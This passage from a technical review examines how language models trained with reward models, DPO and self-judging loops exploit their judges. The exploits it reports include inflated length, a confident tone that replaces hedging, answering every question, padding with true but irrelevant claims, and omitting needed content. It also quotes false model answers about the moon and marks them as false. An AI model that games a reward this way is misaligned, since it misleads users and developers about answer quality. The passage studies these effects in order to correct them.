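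They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On the general questions, simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. Training toward a length must also have changed the text in other ways that the judges preferred, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model was even longer but won only 48% of the time.

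The reward model had learned little besides a preference for length. After Singhal and colleagues balanced its training data so that longer answers had no advantage, its accuracy on the general questions fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used a public set of dialogues in which the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. That 5% difference was enough for DPO to produce answers about twice as long as either average.

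They traced this to DPO's implicit reward, which is computed from the probability ratios in its loss. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the training pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the policy's own answers. A developer who checked only the training data would therefore have missed most of the problem, and in iterative training the policy's own answers become the next round's data.

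### Judges that fall for length, formatting and tone

More recent judges still have these weaknesses. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) selected 150 examples that could mislead a judge, 50 each for length, formatting and tone. The table shows how often each judge preferred the right answer, first without a rubric and then with one.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Tone |
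|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 → 0.66 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.48 → 0.74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.62 → 0.78 | 0.50 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 → 0.82 | 0.50 → 0.78 | 0.48 → 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.38 → 0.80 | 0.54 → 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.40 → 0.80 | 0.52 → 0.80 | 0.62 → 0.90 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.46 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.28 → 0.74 | 0.50 → 0.82 |
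| RM-R1 (reward model) | 0.58 → 0.78 | 0.34 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.66 |
| Nemotron-BRRM (reward model) | 0.42 → 0.68 | 0.36 → 0.58 | 0.50 → 0.70 |

A judge that guessed would usually score between 0.36 and 0.64 on 50 examples. GPT-5.1's 0.62 on length is not clearly better than that, and GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than guessing because length misled them. A rubric raised every score in the table, but the best judge was still wrong on 9 of the 50 length examples. The researchers chose these examples to be misleading, so the error rate on ordinary pairs is probably lower.

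Longer answers score higher on ordinary questions too. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined how language models graded answers to medical questions. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher and scored 0.59 points more on the rubric, after the researchers accounted for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. Some of this advantage may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can include advice that a shorter one leaves out.

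Answers can also grow longer during training when rubrics are used to score them. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), ordinary GRPO with rubric scores made Qwen3.5-2B's typical answer 134% longer. Computing the reward with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, limited the growth to 22%. The two versions scored within 0.1 points of each other on two benchmarks for medical and research questions, so most of the extra text added almost nothing to the rubric scores.

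### What a length-controlled win rate measures

An evaluator that prefers long answers can make growing length look like progress. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo answer the benchmark's prompts normally, in as much detail as possible, and as concisely as possible. Against the normal answers, the detailed ones had a win rate of 64.3% and the concise ones 22.9%.

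Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been the same length. It fits a regression to the evaluator's verdicts:

$$
P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh(\Delta / s) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)
$$

Here θ is the quality of the model, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x. The regression estimates how much length (φ) and difficulty (ψ) affect the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so the tenth extra paragraph counts for much less than the first. Setting Δ to zero and averaging the result over all the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

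For example, suppose the quality and difficulty terms sum to −0.2 and the length term is 0.6. The raw probability of a win is σ(0.4), or 60%. Without the length term it is σ(−0.2), or 45%, so at equal length the model would lose more often than it won.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates under the two instructions were much closer, at 51.6% and 41.9%. The correction also raised the correlation between the model rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. But those voters do not necessarily check facts, and the correction removes only the effect of length, so a confident tone or a tidy list can still help an answer win.

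Controlling for length can reveal a large difference between methods with the same raw win rate. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods, using the same preference data for their judges. Three rounds of an earlier method, GPO, with a 2-billion-parameter judge, gave a raw win rate of 48.3% and answers of 2,582 characters. Their own method, with an 8-billion-parameter judge, gave the same raw rate with answers of 1,600 characters. The length-controlled win rate was 37.7% for GPO and 56.5% for their method.

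### Three rounds with and without a penalty

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of length growth over several rounds. The team started with OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model whose answers averaged 1,376 characters, and used Starling-RM-34B, a fixed reward model, as the judge. (This is a different team from the one that trained reasoning judges.)

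The first round used existing answers from Nectar, a public preference dataset. In later rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each prompt and the judge picked the better one. The researchers ran the loop with ordinary DPO, and again with a length penalty from the second round onward. They left the penalty out of the first round because OpenChat's answers could still grow toward the roughly 2,000 characters that the best models on AlpacaEval wrote.

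| Results from Liu, Zhou and colleagues | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 before training | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Without a length penalty, answers reached about 5,600 characters by the third training round, nearly three times the length of GPT-4 Turbo's. One reply, to a user who wanted to teach a cat French, had started a third set of step-by-step advice when it hit the length limit. With the penalty, answers averaged 2,045 characters.

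The paper's text gives the unpenalized model's length-controlled win rate as "12%". This must be a mistake, since the table gives 45.5%, which is 12 points below the raw rate.

Even 45.5% may be too high. When nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the length term in the regression hardly varies from prompt to prompt, so the regression cannot easily separate the effect of length from the model's quality. Dubois and colleagues also designed it to credit the model's quality before length when the two are hard to separate.

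The later rounds raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval but did not raise scores on Arena-Hard. After three rounds without the penalty, the model's AlpacaEval win rate was 16 points above the one-round model's, but its Arena-Hard score was lower. The penalty recovered only part of this loss, leaving the model 1.4 points below the one-round model on Arena-Hard despite a 21-point lead on AlpacaEval. The paper gives no margins of error for the Arena-Hard scores, so the 1.4-point difference may be noise, but a gain as large as the one on AlpacaEval should still have been visible.

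### Where to put the correction

A developer can correct for length in the loss, in the choice of pairs or in the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues used the loss, with a term that Park and colleagues had derived for single-round training:

$$
L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\Big)
$$

The lengths |y_w| and |y_l| are in tokens, and α was 0.02. When the winner is longer, the penalty adds to its margin. This treats the extra length as part of the reason it won, which leaves less for the policy to learn from the pair.

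At the first training step, the two log-ratios are zero. If the winner is 100 tokens longer, the length term is 0.02 × 100 = 2. The pair's weight in the update is one minus σ of the quantity in the large brackets, so it falls from 0.50 to 0.12. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88, about seven times the weight for the longer winner.

With the same numbers, the penalty means an answer 100 tokens longer must win 88% of comparisons before the loss favors it. A winner that is 200 tokens longer has an initial weight of only 0.02, even when it won because it was correct and the shorter answer was wrong.

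*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* leaves the loss alone and changes the pairs. For each prompt, the researchers define a top tier and a bottom tier of scores, then take the shortest answer in the top tier as the winner and the longest in the bottom tier as the loser. A number ρ sets the width of the tiers as a share of the full range of scores. (It has nothing to do with the probability ratio ρ(y) in the DPO loss.) If the scores run from 3.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4, each tier is 0.4 points wide:

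- the top tier runs from 4.4 to 4.8;
- the bottom tier runs from 3.8 to 4.2.

Suppose the answer scored 4.8 has 2,600 characters and the one scored 3.8 has 900. Choosing by score alone would train the policy toward a winner 1,700 characters longer than the loser. If the tiers also contain an answer scored 4.5 with 1,400 characters and one scored 4.1 with 3,000, the rule picks those, and the winner is 1,600 characters shorter. But the score gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4, so a noisy judge is more likely to have misordered the pair.

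The rule kept lengths almost constant. Over four rounds with judge training, the average answer rose from 1,943 to 2,003 characters. Without the rule, answers in the final round would have averaged 2,212 characters.

In the fourth round of the comparison run, which had no judge training, widening the tier by raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 cut the average answer from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. The length-controlled win rate rose from 34.7% to 35.8%, but the raw rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%. Filtering out answers over 2,500 characters gave a length-controlled rate of 32.9%, lower than with either value of ρ.

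Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the self-judge with Starling-RM-34B, the judge from Liu and colleagues' experiment. After one round, the length-controlled win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for the self-judge. They suspect that the reward model's length bias caused the lower score.

A third option is to subtract a length penalty from each score before choosing the pairs. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a model trained with DPO scored its own answers by its implicit reward, much as CREAM does. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. Without the penalty, the preferred answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

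The researchers then searched for the penalty per character that would bring this average difference closest to zero. A penalty of 0.023 per character brought the difference to −21. With that penalty, an answer 1,000 characters longer than another needed an implicit reward 23 points higher to beat it.

The size of the charge mattered a great deal. The table shows results after one round for Zephyr-7B, which had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% before this training:

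| Charge per character | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

Without a length penalty, the round did almost nothing except make answers longer. Doubling the penalty cut answers to about a third of that length and lost most of the benefit. Searching for the right penalty takes little compute because it only requires choosing the preference pairs again, without retraining the model. A developer can repeat the search each round as the policy's answers change.

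### Penalties that overshoot

The policy can still learn a length preference when the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers is zero. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes the opposite problem, a judge that preferred short, conversational replies. The shorter answer won in 68% of the pairs where the judge's verdicts were consistent, and DPO made the replies too short. Balancing lengths across the dataset did not help. Replies still shrank to 170 characters when the two answers in each pair differed by at most 30, because the conversational style the judge liked also tends to be brief. Adding a little ordinary supervised training to the loss brought the length back to 213 characters, within the target range.

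Penalties subtracted from the reward have a related weakness in reinforcement learning. If the reward is the score minus a charge for length, a policy can gain by writing less even when its answer is worthless. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that such penalties lowered performance at every strength they tried. They multiply instead:

$$
\text{reward} = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell / \bar{\ell}}
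$$

R is the original score, ℓ is the answer's length, and ℓ̄ is the average length of the policy's answers to that prompt. If α is 1, for example, a correct answer with an R of 1 gets a reward of 0.67 at half the average length and 0.33 at twice the average. A wrong answer with an R of 0 gets no reward at any length, so the policy can't gain reward just by writing short answers.

On 500 mathematics problems, this method cut the average solution from 5,788 tokens to 2,405, and the score rose slightly, from 87.2 to 88.7. The rewards came from an answer key. An ordinary judge can give a false answer a high R, and the formula then rewards a short false answer more than a long one. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) tests another method on open-ended prompts, where its length-adjusted scores stayed close to those from training on quality alone.

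Updating the judge can also remove the incentive to write more. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the judge learns to distinguish the policy's answers from those of human experts, and the policy earns reward for answers that look expert. Against a frozen judge, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Against a continually refitted judge, it grew only from 553 to 648, and the resulting policy won 84.2% of direct comparisons with the policy trained against the frozen judge. The refitted judge could still use length as evidence, but it could have easily identified answers much longer than the experts' as the policy's. This method needs expert answers, which a purely self-rewarding loop lacks.

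### Shorter answers that are still false

Liu and colleagues printed two third-round answers to the question of why the moon is visible during the day. The model trained without a penalty wrote roughly four times as much as the penalized one. The researchers chose the pair to show the difference in length and did not discuss accuracy, but both answers contain many false statements.

| Subject | Long answer, no penalty | Short answer, with penalty | The facts |
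|---|---|---|---|
| Full moon | The easiest phase to see by day | Highly visible by day | It rises around sunset and is up mainly at night |
| Brightness | A full moon looks brighter than the sun | No error | The sun looks about 400,000 times brighter |
| Time above the horizon | The moon is always in the sky during the day | No such claim | It is often below the horizon by day |
| Quarter moon | Described as a crescent | Last quarter described as "waxing gibbous" | Half of the visible face is lit, and at last quarter it is waning |
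| New moon | No error | The best time to see the moon by day, when it is opposite the sun | It is in nearly the same direction as the sun and lost in the glare |
| Distance | The moon is never farther from the sun than its own diameter | No such claim | The sun is about 150 million kilometers away |
| Eclipses | A lunar eclipse can appear by day as a "ring of fire" | No such claim | A ring of fire is a type of solar eclipse |
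| Seasons | Equinoxes and solstices make the moon visible for longer by day | The moon is high by day at the winter solstice because the sun is low | The sun's height does not raise the moon |

The short answer has at least five false statements, counting its two about the new moon separately, which is fewer than the long one but probably more per sentence. The long answer also contradicts itself. At one point it correctly says the moon is easiest to see by day around first and last quarter and harder to see when full, whereas the short answer gives the worst possible time as the best.

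One pair of answers cannot show how often either model was wrong, but the penalized model's benchmark scores are also mixed:

| Penalized model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 52.5% | 55.1% | 57.9% | 57.6% |
| GSM8K | 72.0% | 73.7% | 66.4% | 65.8% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 63.0% | 61.4% | 61.5% |

This leaderboard scores TruthfulQA by the probabilities a model gives to listed answers. A model can therefore score higher and still write false statements, such as that the moon is best seen by day when it is new, so the rise on TruthfulQA may not be the improvement in truthfulness that Liu and colleagues take it to be. The drop on GSM8K amounts to about 82 more wrong answers out of 1,319.

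The penalty may not have caused that drop. GSM8K accuracy fell in the second round, which introduced both the penalty and training on the policy's own answers. Scores for the unpenalized model would have helped separate the two effects, but the paper has none on these benchmarks.

A later experiment did isolate the length penalty. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a fixed reward model, with four runs at each of three penalty sizes. The largest penalty subtracted 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens.

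| Results from Lamparth and colleagues | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, written answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

With the penalty, answers became a sixth shorter, and the model got far more factual questions wrong while expressing more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the problem.

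Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a shift from one exploit to another. Reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores. When extra length no longer raises the score, more confident wording still can, and dropping a phrase such as "I may be wrong" also saves tokens. This explains the higher confidence better than it explains the lost accuracy. The experiment does not link that loss to a particular change in the answers.

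Sycophancy could grow in the same way. The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people who other users said had behaved badly. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, so a length penalty could favor agreement. In the researchers' training runs, though, sycophancy did not change significantly.

They also prove that a developer cannot use a score computed on a fixed set of answers to distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of each answer is known. The developer has to examine what the policy writes after training with the correction. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed was published with enough of this evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend tracking length, stated confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

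## Measuring truthfulness from round to round

A developer can repeat the held-out truth check after each round. But every test of correctness misses some of the model's behavior, and training can change the behavior it misses. A better score may then mean only that the model has changed its answering style or learned to refuse more questions.

### What each test counts

TruthfulQA is the usual starting point. *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (2024) lists 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. Many of the questions invite a common misconception. The multiple-choice forms use only the probabilities the model gives to listed answers, as do the leaderboard scores for the length penalty. MC1 is the share of questions where the single true answer gets the highest probability. MC2 allows several true answers and divides their total probability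 by the total for all listed answers.

Suppose two true answers have probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0002, and two false ones have 0.0003 and 0.0001. The MC2 score is 0.0008 divided by 0.0012, or 0.67. But the four answers together have only a 0.12% probability, so the model will almost certainly write an answer that isn't among the four.

In the written form, the model answers in its own words, so the test needs a grader. Results on the written and multiple-choice forms can disagree. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to imitate factually correct answers. Its written answers then overlapped more with TruthfulQA's reference answers (BLEU rose from 0.106 to 0.155), but its multiple-choice accuracy (MC1) fell from 50.0% to 39.3%. Word overlap is a crude measure, but language models used as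 graders can also disagree with one another. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the grader, and up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades changed.

Closed-book questions require the model to give a short fact without looking anything up. They are easy to grade, although exact matching can penalize wordy answers, as it may have done in the first self-rewarding run. They reveal little about the accuracy of the many incidental claims in a long answer.

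Accuracy on these questions depends on how often the model declines to answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two rewards based on known answers. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave "I don't know" a reward of 0. The table shows averages over four sets of questions, without access to documents:

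| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| "I don't know" counts as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| "I don't know" earns 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The first reward did best on accuracy alone, but it gained those 4.6 points by making the model answer everything, and wrong answers rose by 10.2 points. A model can also raise its accuracy on attempted questions by attempting fewer. A developer therefore needs all three columns for every round.

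The usual score for calibration, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|
$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30. A model that is always 20% confident and right 20% of the time has an error of zero, so a well-calibrated model can still give mostly false answers. The error also depends on the conversation. In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, prompting the model a second time, without any training, sharply increased its calibration error on TruthfulQA and lowered its accuracy.

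Sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to suit the user. They miss errors that don't depend on the user, so a model can pass the tests and still give wrong answers.

### An answer that gains truths and errors together

Long answers need claim-by-claim checking. Tools such as FActScore and VeriScore use a language model to split an answer into separate claims and compare each one with retrieved documents. If S of an answer's T claims have support, its precision is S/T. Some researchers combine precision with a measure of how much the answer covers:

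$$
P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}
$$

K is the number of supported claims that counts as full coverage. Suppose a policy's answer grows over several rounds from 8 claims to 24, and the checker makes no mistakes:

| Invented answer | Early round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 7 | 18 |
| False claims | 1 | 6 |
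| Error rate | 12.5% | 25% |
| F1@20 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The later answer has 11 more true claims and 5 more false ones. Its error rate doubles, yet its F1 score rises because coverage improves by more than precision falls. If the later answer kept the first eight claims, 5 of the 16 new ones (31%) are false, so the added text is much less reliable than the original. A developer who reports only the number of true claims or F1 would call this progress, so a report on each round should include the number of false claims and the error rate.

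Real checkers also make mistakes. If the search finds no support for a true claim, the checker gives it the same label as a false one. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. Two runs of the checker on the same answer produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

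Two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, the checker was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so the error rates it measures are probably too high. Comparisons between rounds can still be useful if the developer keeps the checker, the evidence source and K the same.

### A model trained on its own true and false answers

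In most self-rewarding loops, the judge scores answers for general quality. In *GRATH*, Chen, Song and Li (2024) made truth the only criterion. They asked Llama-2-Chat-7B to write one correct and one incorrect answer to each of about 1,100 science exam questions, then labeled the answer meant to be correct as preferred and the other as rejected. No judge scored the answers, so the labels depended entirely on the model's own knowledge.

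After a first run of DPO, the model rewrote the correct answers, and a second run used the new versions paired with the original incorrect answers. MC1 accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 30.2% to 54.7%, and MC2 rose from 45.3% to 69.1%. The same procedure raised the MC1 accuracy of another model, Zephyr, from 42.2% to 53.9%, but its MMLU score fell from 60.7% to 51.4%. The paper understates this nine-point loss by calling it a slight trade-off.

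The model probably did not learn many new facts. Some of the answers it labeled correct were wrong, and it had no outside source to correct them. When the researchers trained on the exam's official answers instead, MC1 reached only 36.7%. Adding those answers to the prompt that generated the pairs also worsened the results.

The prompt contained six examples from TruthfulQA, and the gain was smaller when the examples came from another dataset. In a separate test, training on true and false answers rewritten in a Shakespearean style also reduced the gain. Part of the gain therefore probably came from learning to prefer answers that resembled TruthfulQA's true ones.

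MC1 accuracy usually peaked after three or four runs of DPO, and then performance declined on all the benchmarks. At about the same point, MC2 became undefined. Chen, Song and Li suggest that the model had overfitted and gave fluent text almost no probability, which would make MC2's denominator close to zero. If they are right, MC1 was near its peak while the model was losing its ability to write normal sentences.

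Before each of those runs, the researchers updated the DPO reference to the latest model. They also ran ten rounds with the original model as a fixed reference. In these rounds, TruthfulQA scores rose steadily, MC2 remained defined, and the other benchmarks stayed stable. The best TruthfulQA scores were lower than with the moving reference because the loss kept pulling the model back toward its starting point.

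For a long training loop, the fixed reference looks safer. But all these results are multiple-choice scores, so they don't cover the model's written answers.

### When the judge prefers good answers in general

Chaduvula and colleagues tried to correct preference pairs that reward a false answer. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer in a public preference dataset as factual or not. If the preferred answer was false and the rejected one true, they swapped the two. They also changed the DPO loss for pairs with one true and one false answer:

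$$
L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l) - \lambda\,\Delta h\big]\Big)
$$

Δh is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 if the two answers have the same label. With λ at 100, the setting in the main experiments, and β at 0.1, a pair with Δh = 1 starts with a weight of almost 1 in the update instead of 0.50. It keeps most of that weight until the factual answer's log-ratio exceeds the other answer's by about 100.

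On Qwen2.5-14B, standard DPO lowered MC1 accuracy on TruthfulQA from 50.0% to 47.2%, a difference of 14 questions out of 500 that could be chance. MC2 rose from 35.7% to 36.2%. The modified method reached 58.5% on MC1 and 53.1% on MC2.

Written answers provide broader evidence. GPT-4o-mini graded answers from seven models, and standard DPO increased the share of answers with noticeable factual errors in five of them. The modified loss did better than standard DPO on all seven, but it still left Gemma-2-2B with more errors than before training (11.6% compared with 9.8%), although the paper describes consistent improvement over both standard DPO and the original models. GPT-4o-mini also labeled the training data, which may make the new method look better than it is.

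This was a single round of training on a fixed dataset, so it does not show how errors change over many rounds. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to repeated rounds, because its policy learned continuously from its own new answers. A language model judge scored those answers for overall quality from 0 to 10. For Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, while the error rate on short questions fell slightly, from 60.6% to 58.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1.

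### Moral arguments that the model judges itself

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. They used a larger model to extract dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, and a logic program checked that in each a person could fulfill either of two duties but not both. They posed the remaining 156 dilemmas from the viewpoint of each of five ethical theories, making 780 prompts.

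The policy, Gemma-4 E4B, wrote eight arguments for each prompt. It then acted as judge and compared all 28 pairs in both orders, using the same weights, which changed at every training step. If its choice depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers converted these results into a strength s for each argument:

$$
P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu\,e^{s_j}}, \qquad \nu > 1
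$$

The parameter ν allows for ties. If ν were 2, two equally strong arguments would each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third. Arguments stronger than the others in their group earned more reward, with a penalty for length.

Training made two passes over the prompts. The researchers then tested the policy on tasks unlike the dilemmas:

| Results from De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Before | After |
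|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flip when two options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| As judge, leaves a pair of human arguments unresolved | 33.5% | 47.3% |

The first row uses 680 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, and the next three use 1,391 posts asking for advice. The policy became much more decisive, but its judgment did not improve. It was as likely as before to side with the narrator, even when the other party told the same story. Of these tests of the policy, only the fables have a clear correct answer, and the policy did worse on them.

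The policy graded its own replies for indirectness and framing, so the researchers had a frozen 31-billion-parameter model grade them again. Its grades also showed indirect advice falling by 10.6 points and acceptance of the user's framing rising by 4.3 points. The two graders agreed only weakly on individual replies, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

After training, the policy also used "must" and "should" far more often, and words such as "because" and "even if" less often. Arguments with more words of obligation tended to earn more reward, so the judge's scores probably reinforced this style. The arguments grew from 780 words to 1,078 despite the length penalty. The penalty compared each argument with the other seven in its group, so if all eight became 38% longer, none lost any reward.

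After training, the policy compared arguments less consistently, even though its verdicts became steadier. As judge, it changed its choice when the order of the arguments was swapped in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%, and it declared more ties. On pairs it could resolve both before and after training, its agreement with human ratings hardly changed (82.4% and 82.2%). A developer who tracked only that agreement would have missed the increase in comparisons without a clear result.

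De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts will tend to accept the prompt's premise, because questioning it takes more work. Prompting had a similar effect. With four example answers in its prompt, the untrained model became even more direct and consistent. It also sided with the narrator less often (26.8%) and accepted the user's framing more often (29.0%).

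The researchers also trained two other versions, one on synthetic dilemmas and one with a reward that shaped the model's private reasoning as well as its answer. Both kept the gain in consistency and sided with the narrator more often than the main version did. Each version had only one training run. None used a fixed judge, so the experiment can't show whether self-judging caused these changes or any reward for good arguments would have caused them too.

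### Whether lost hedging is lost honesty

The fall in indirect advice from 25.5% to 6.2% could be good or bad for honesty. A hedge is honest if it reflects real doubt, but if the model is confident, a vague answer hides that confidence, and removing the hedge makes the answer more honest.

Some of the results suggest that the policy had more reason to be firm. Its verdicts depended less on the order of the options, as we would expect from a model with a more settled view. It also recognized ambiguity in the difficult scenarios slightly more often than before (19.1% compared with 16.0%) and used words such as "may" and "might" more often in its arguments, so it had not simply learned to deny that a question was hard.

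But the model can form a settled view from a premise it never examined. If a user describes a partner as selfish, a direct verdict sounds more certain than a hedged one, even though the model has only the user's account. The model's greater acceptance of the user's framing makes this mistake more likely. The lower fable score is also a concern, but that task only required choosing a moral, so the score doesn't measure how confident the model was when it chose wrongly.

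To settle the question, the experiment would need to measure the policy's confidence, for example by asking it in a separate conversation how likely its verdict is to be right and whether it accepts the user's account. If its answers stayed the same while its advice became firmer, honesty would have declined. So far, the evidence that honesty declined is stronger in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with length penalties, where stated confidence rose as accuracy fell.

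### Rewards for factual claims

A developer can also reward factual accuracy directly, but policies exploit this reward too. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward based on VeriScore:

$$
R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,B
$$

The first term is roughly precision, and the second increases with the number of supported claims. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The table shows averages over six sets of questions that need long answers. GPT-4o judged the comparisons with the original model used to calculate the win rates.

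| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on detail (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

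The second version had the highest precision and the lowest win rate. It had learned to add general statements that were true but did little to answer the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had no details of his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The weight on detail can reverse the ranking of two answers. In the earlier example, the answer with 7 true claims out of 8 scores 0.78 on the precision term, and the one with 18 out of 24 scores 0.72. With λ at 0.1, the detail term adds 0.21 to the first and 0.29 to the second. If the judge rates them equally, the longer answer gets the higher reward despite having twice the error rate.

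The opposite exploit is to say less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave Qwen3-4B a reward of 1 if no sentence in its answer was unsupported or contradicted, and 0 otherwise. They measured coverage against a list of points that a good answer to each question should include.

| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage score | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
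| Before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and preference | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The support-only reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but part of the improvement came from leaving out things the user needed. This effect was larger with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where the support-only reward cut coverage from 0.364 to 0.163. Rewarding coverage alone produced long answers that nearly always contained an unsupported sentence. The combined reward improved both support and coverage, but it improved support much less than the support-only reward did.

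### A reward for answers with no errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues also used an all-or-nothing reward but lost much less. A verifier, Qwen3-32B, compared each whole answer with documents retrieved from the web. The answer earned 1 if the verifier found no contradiction and 0 if it found any.

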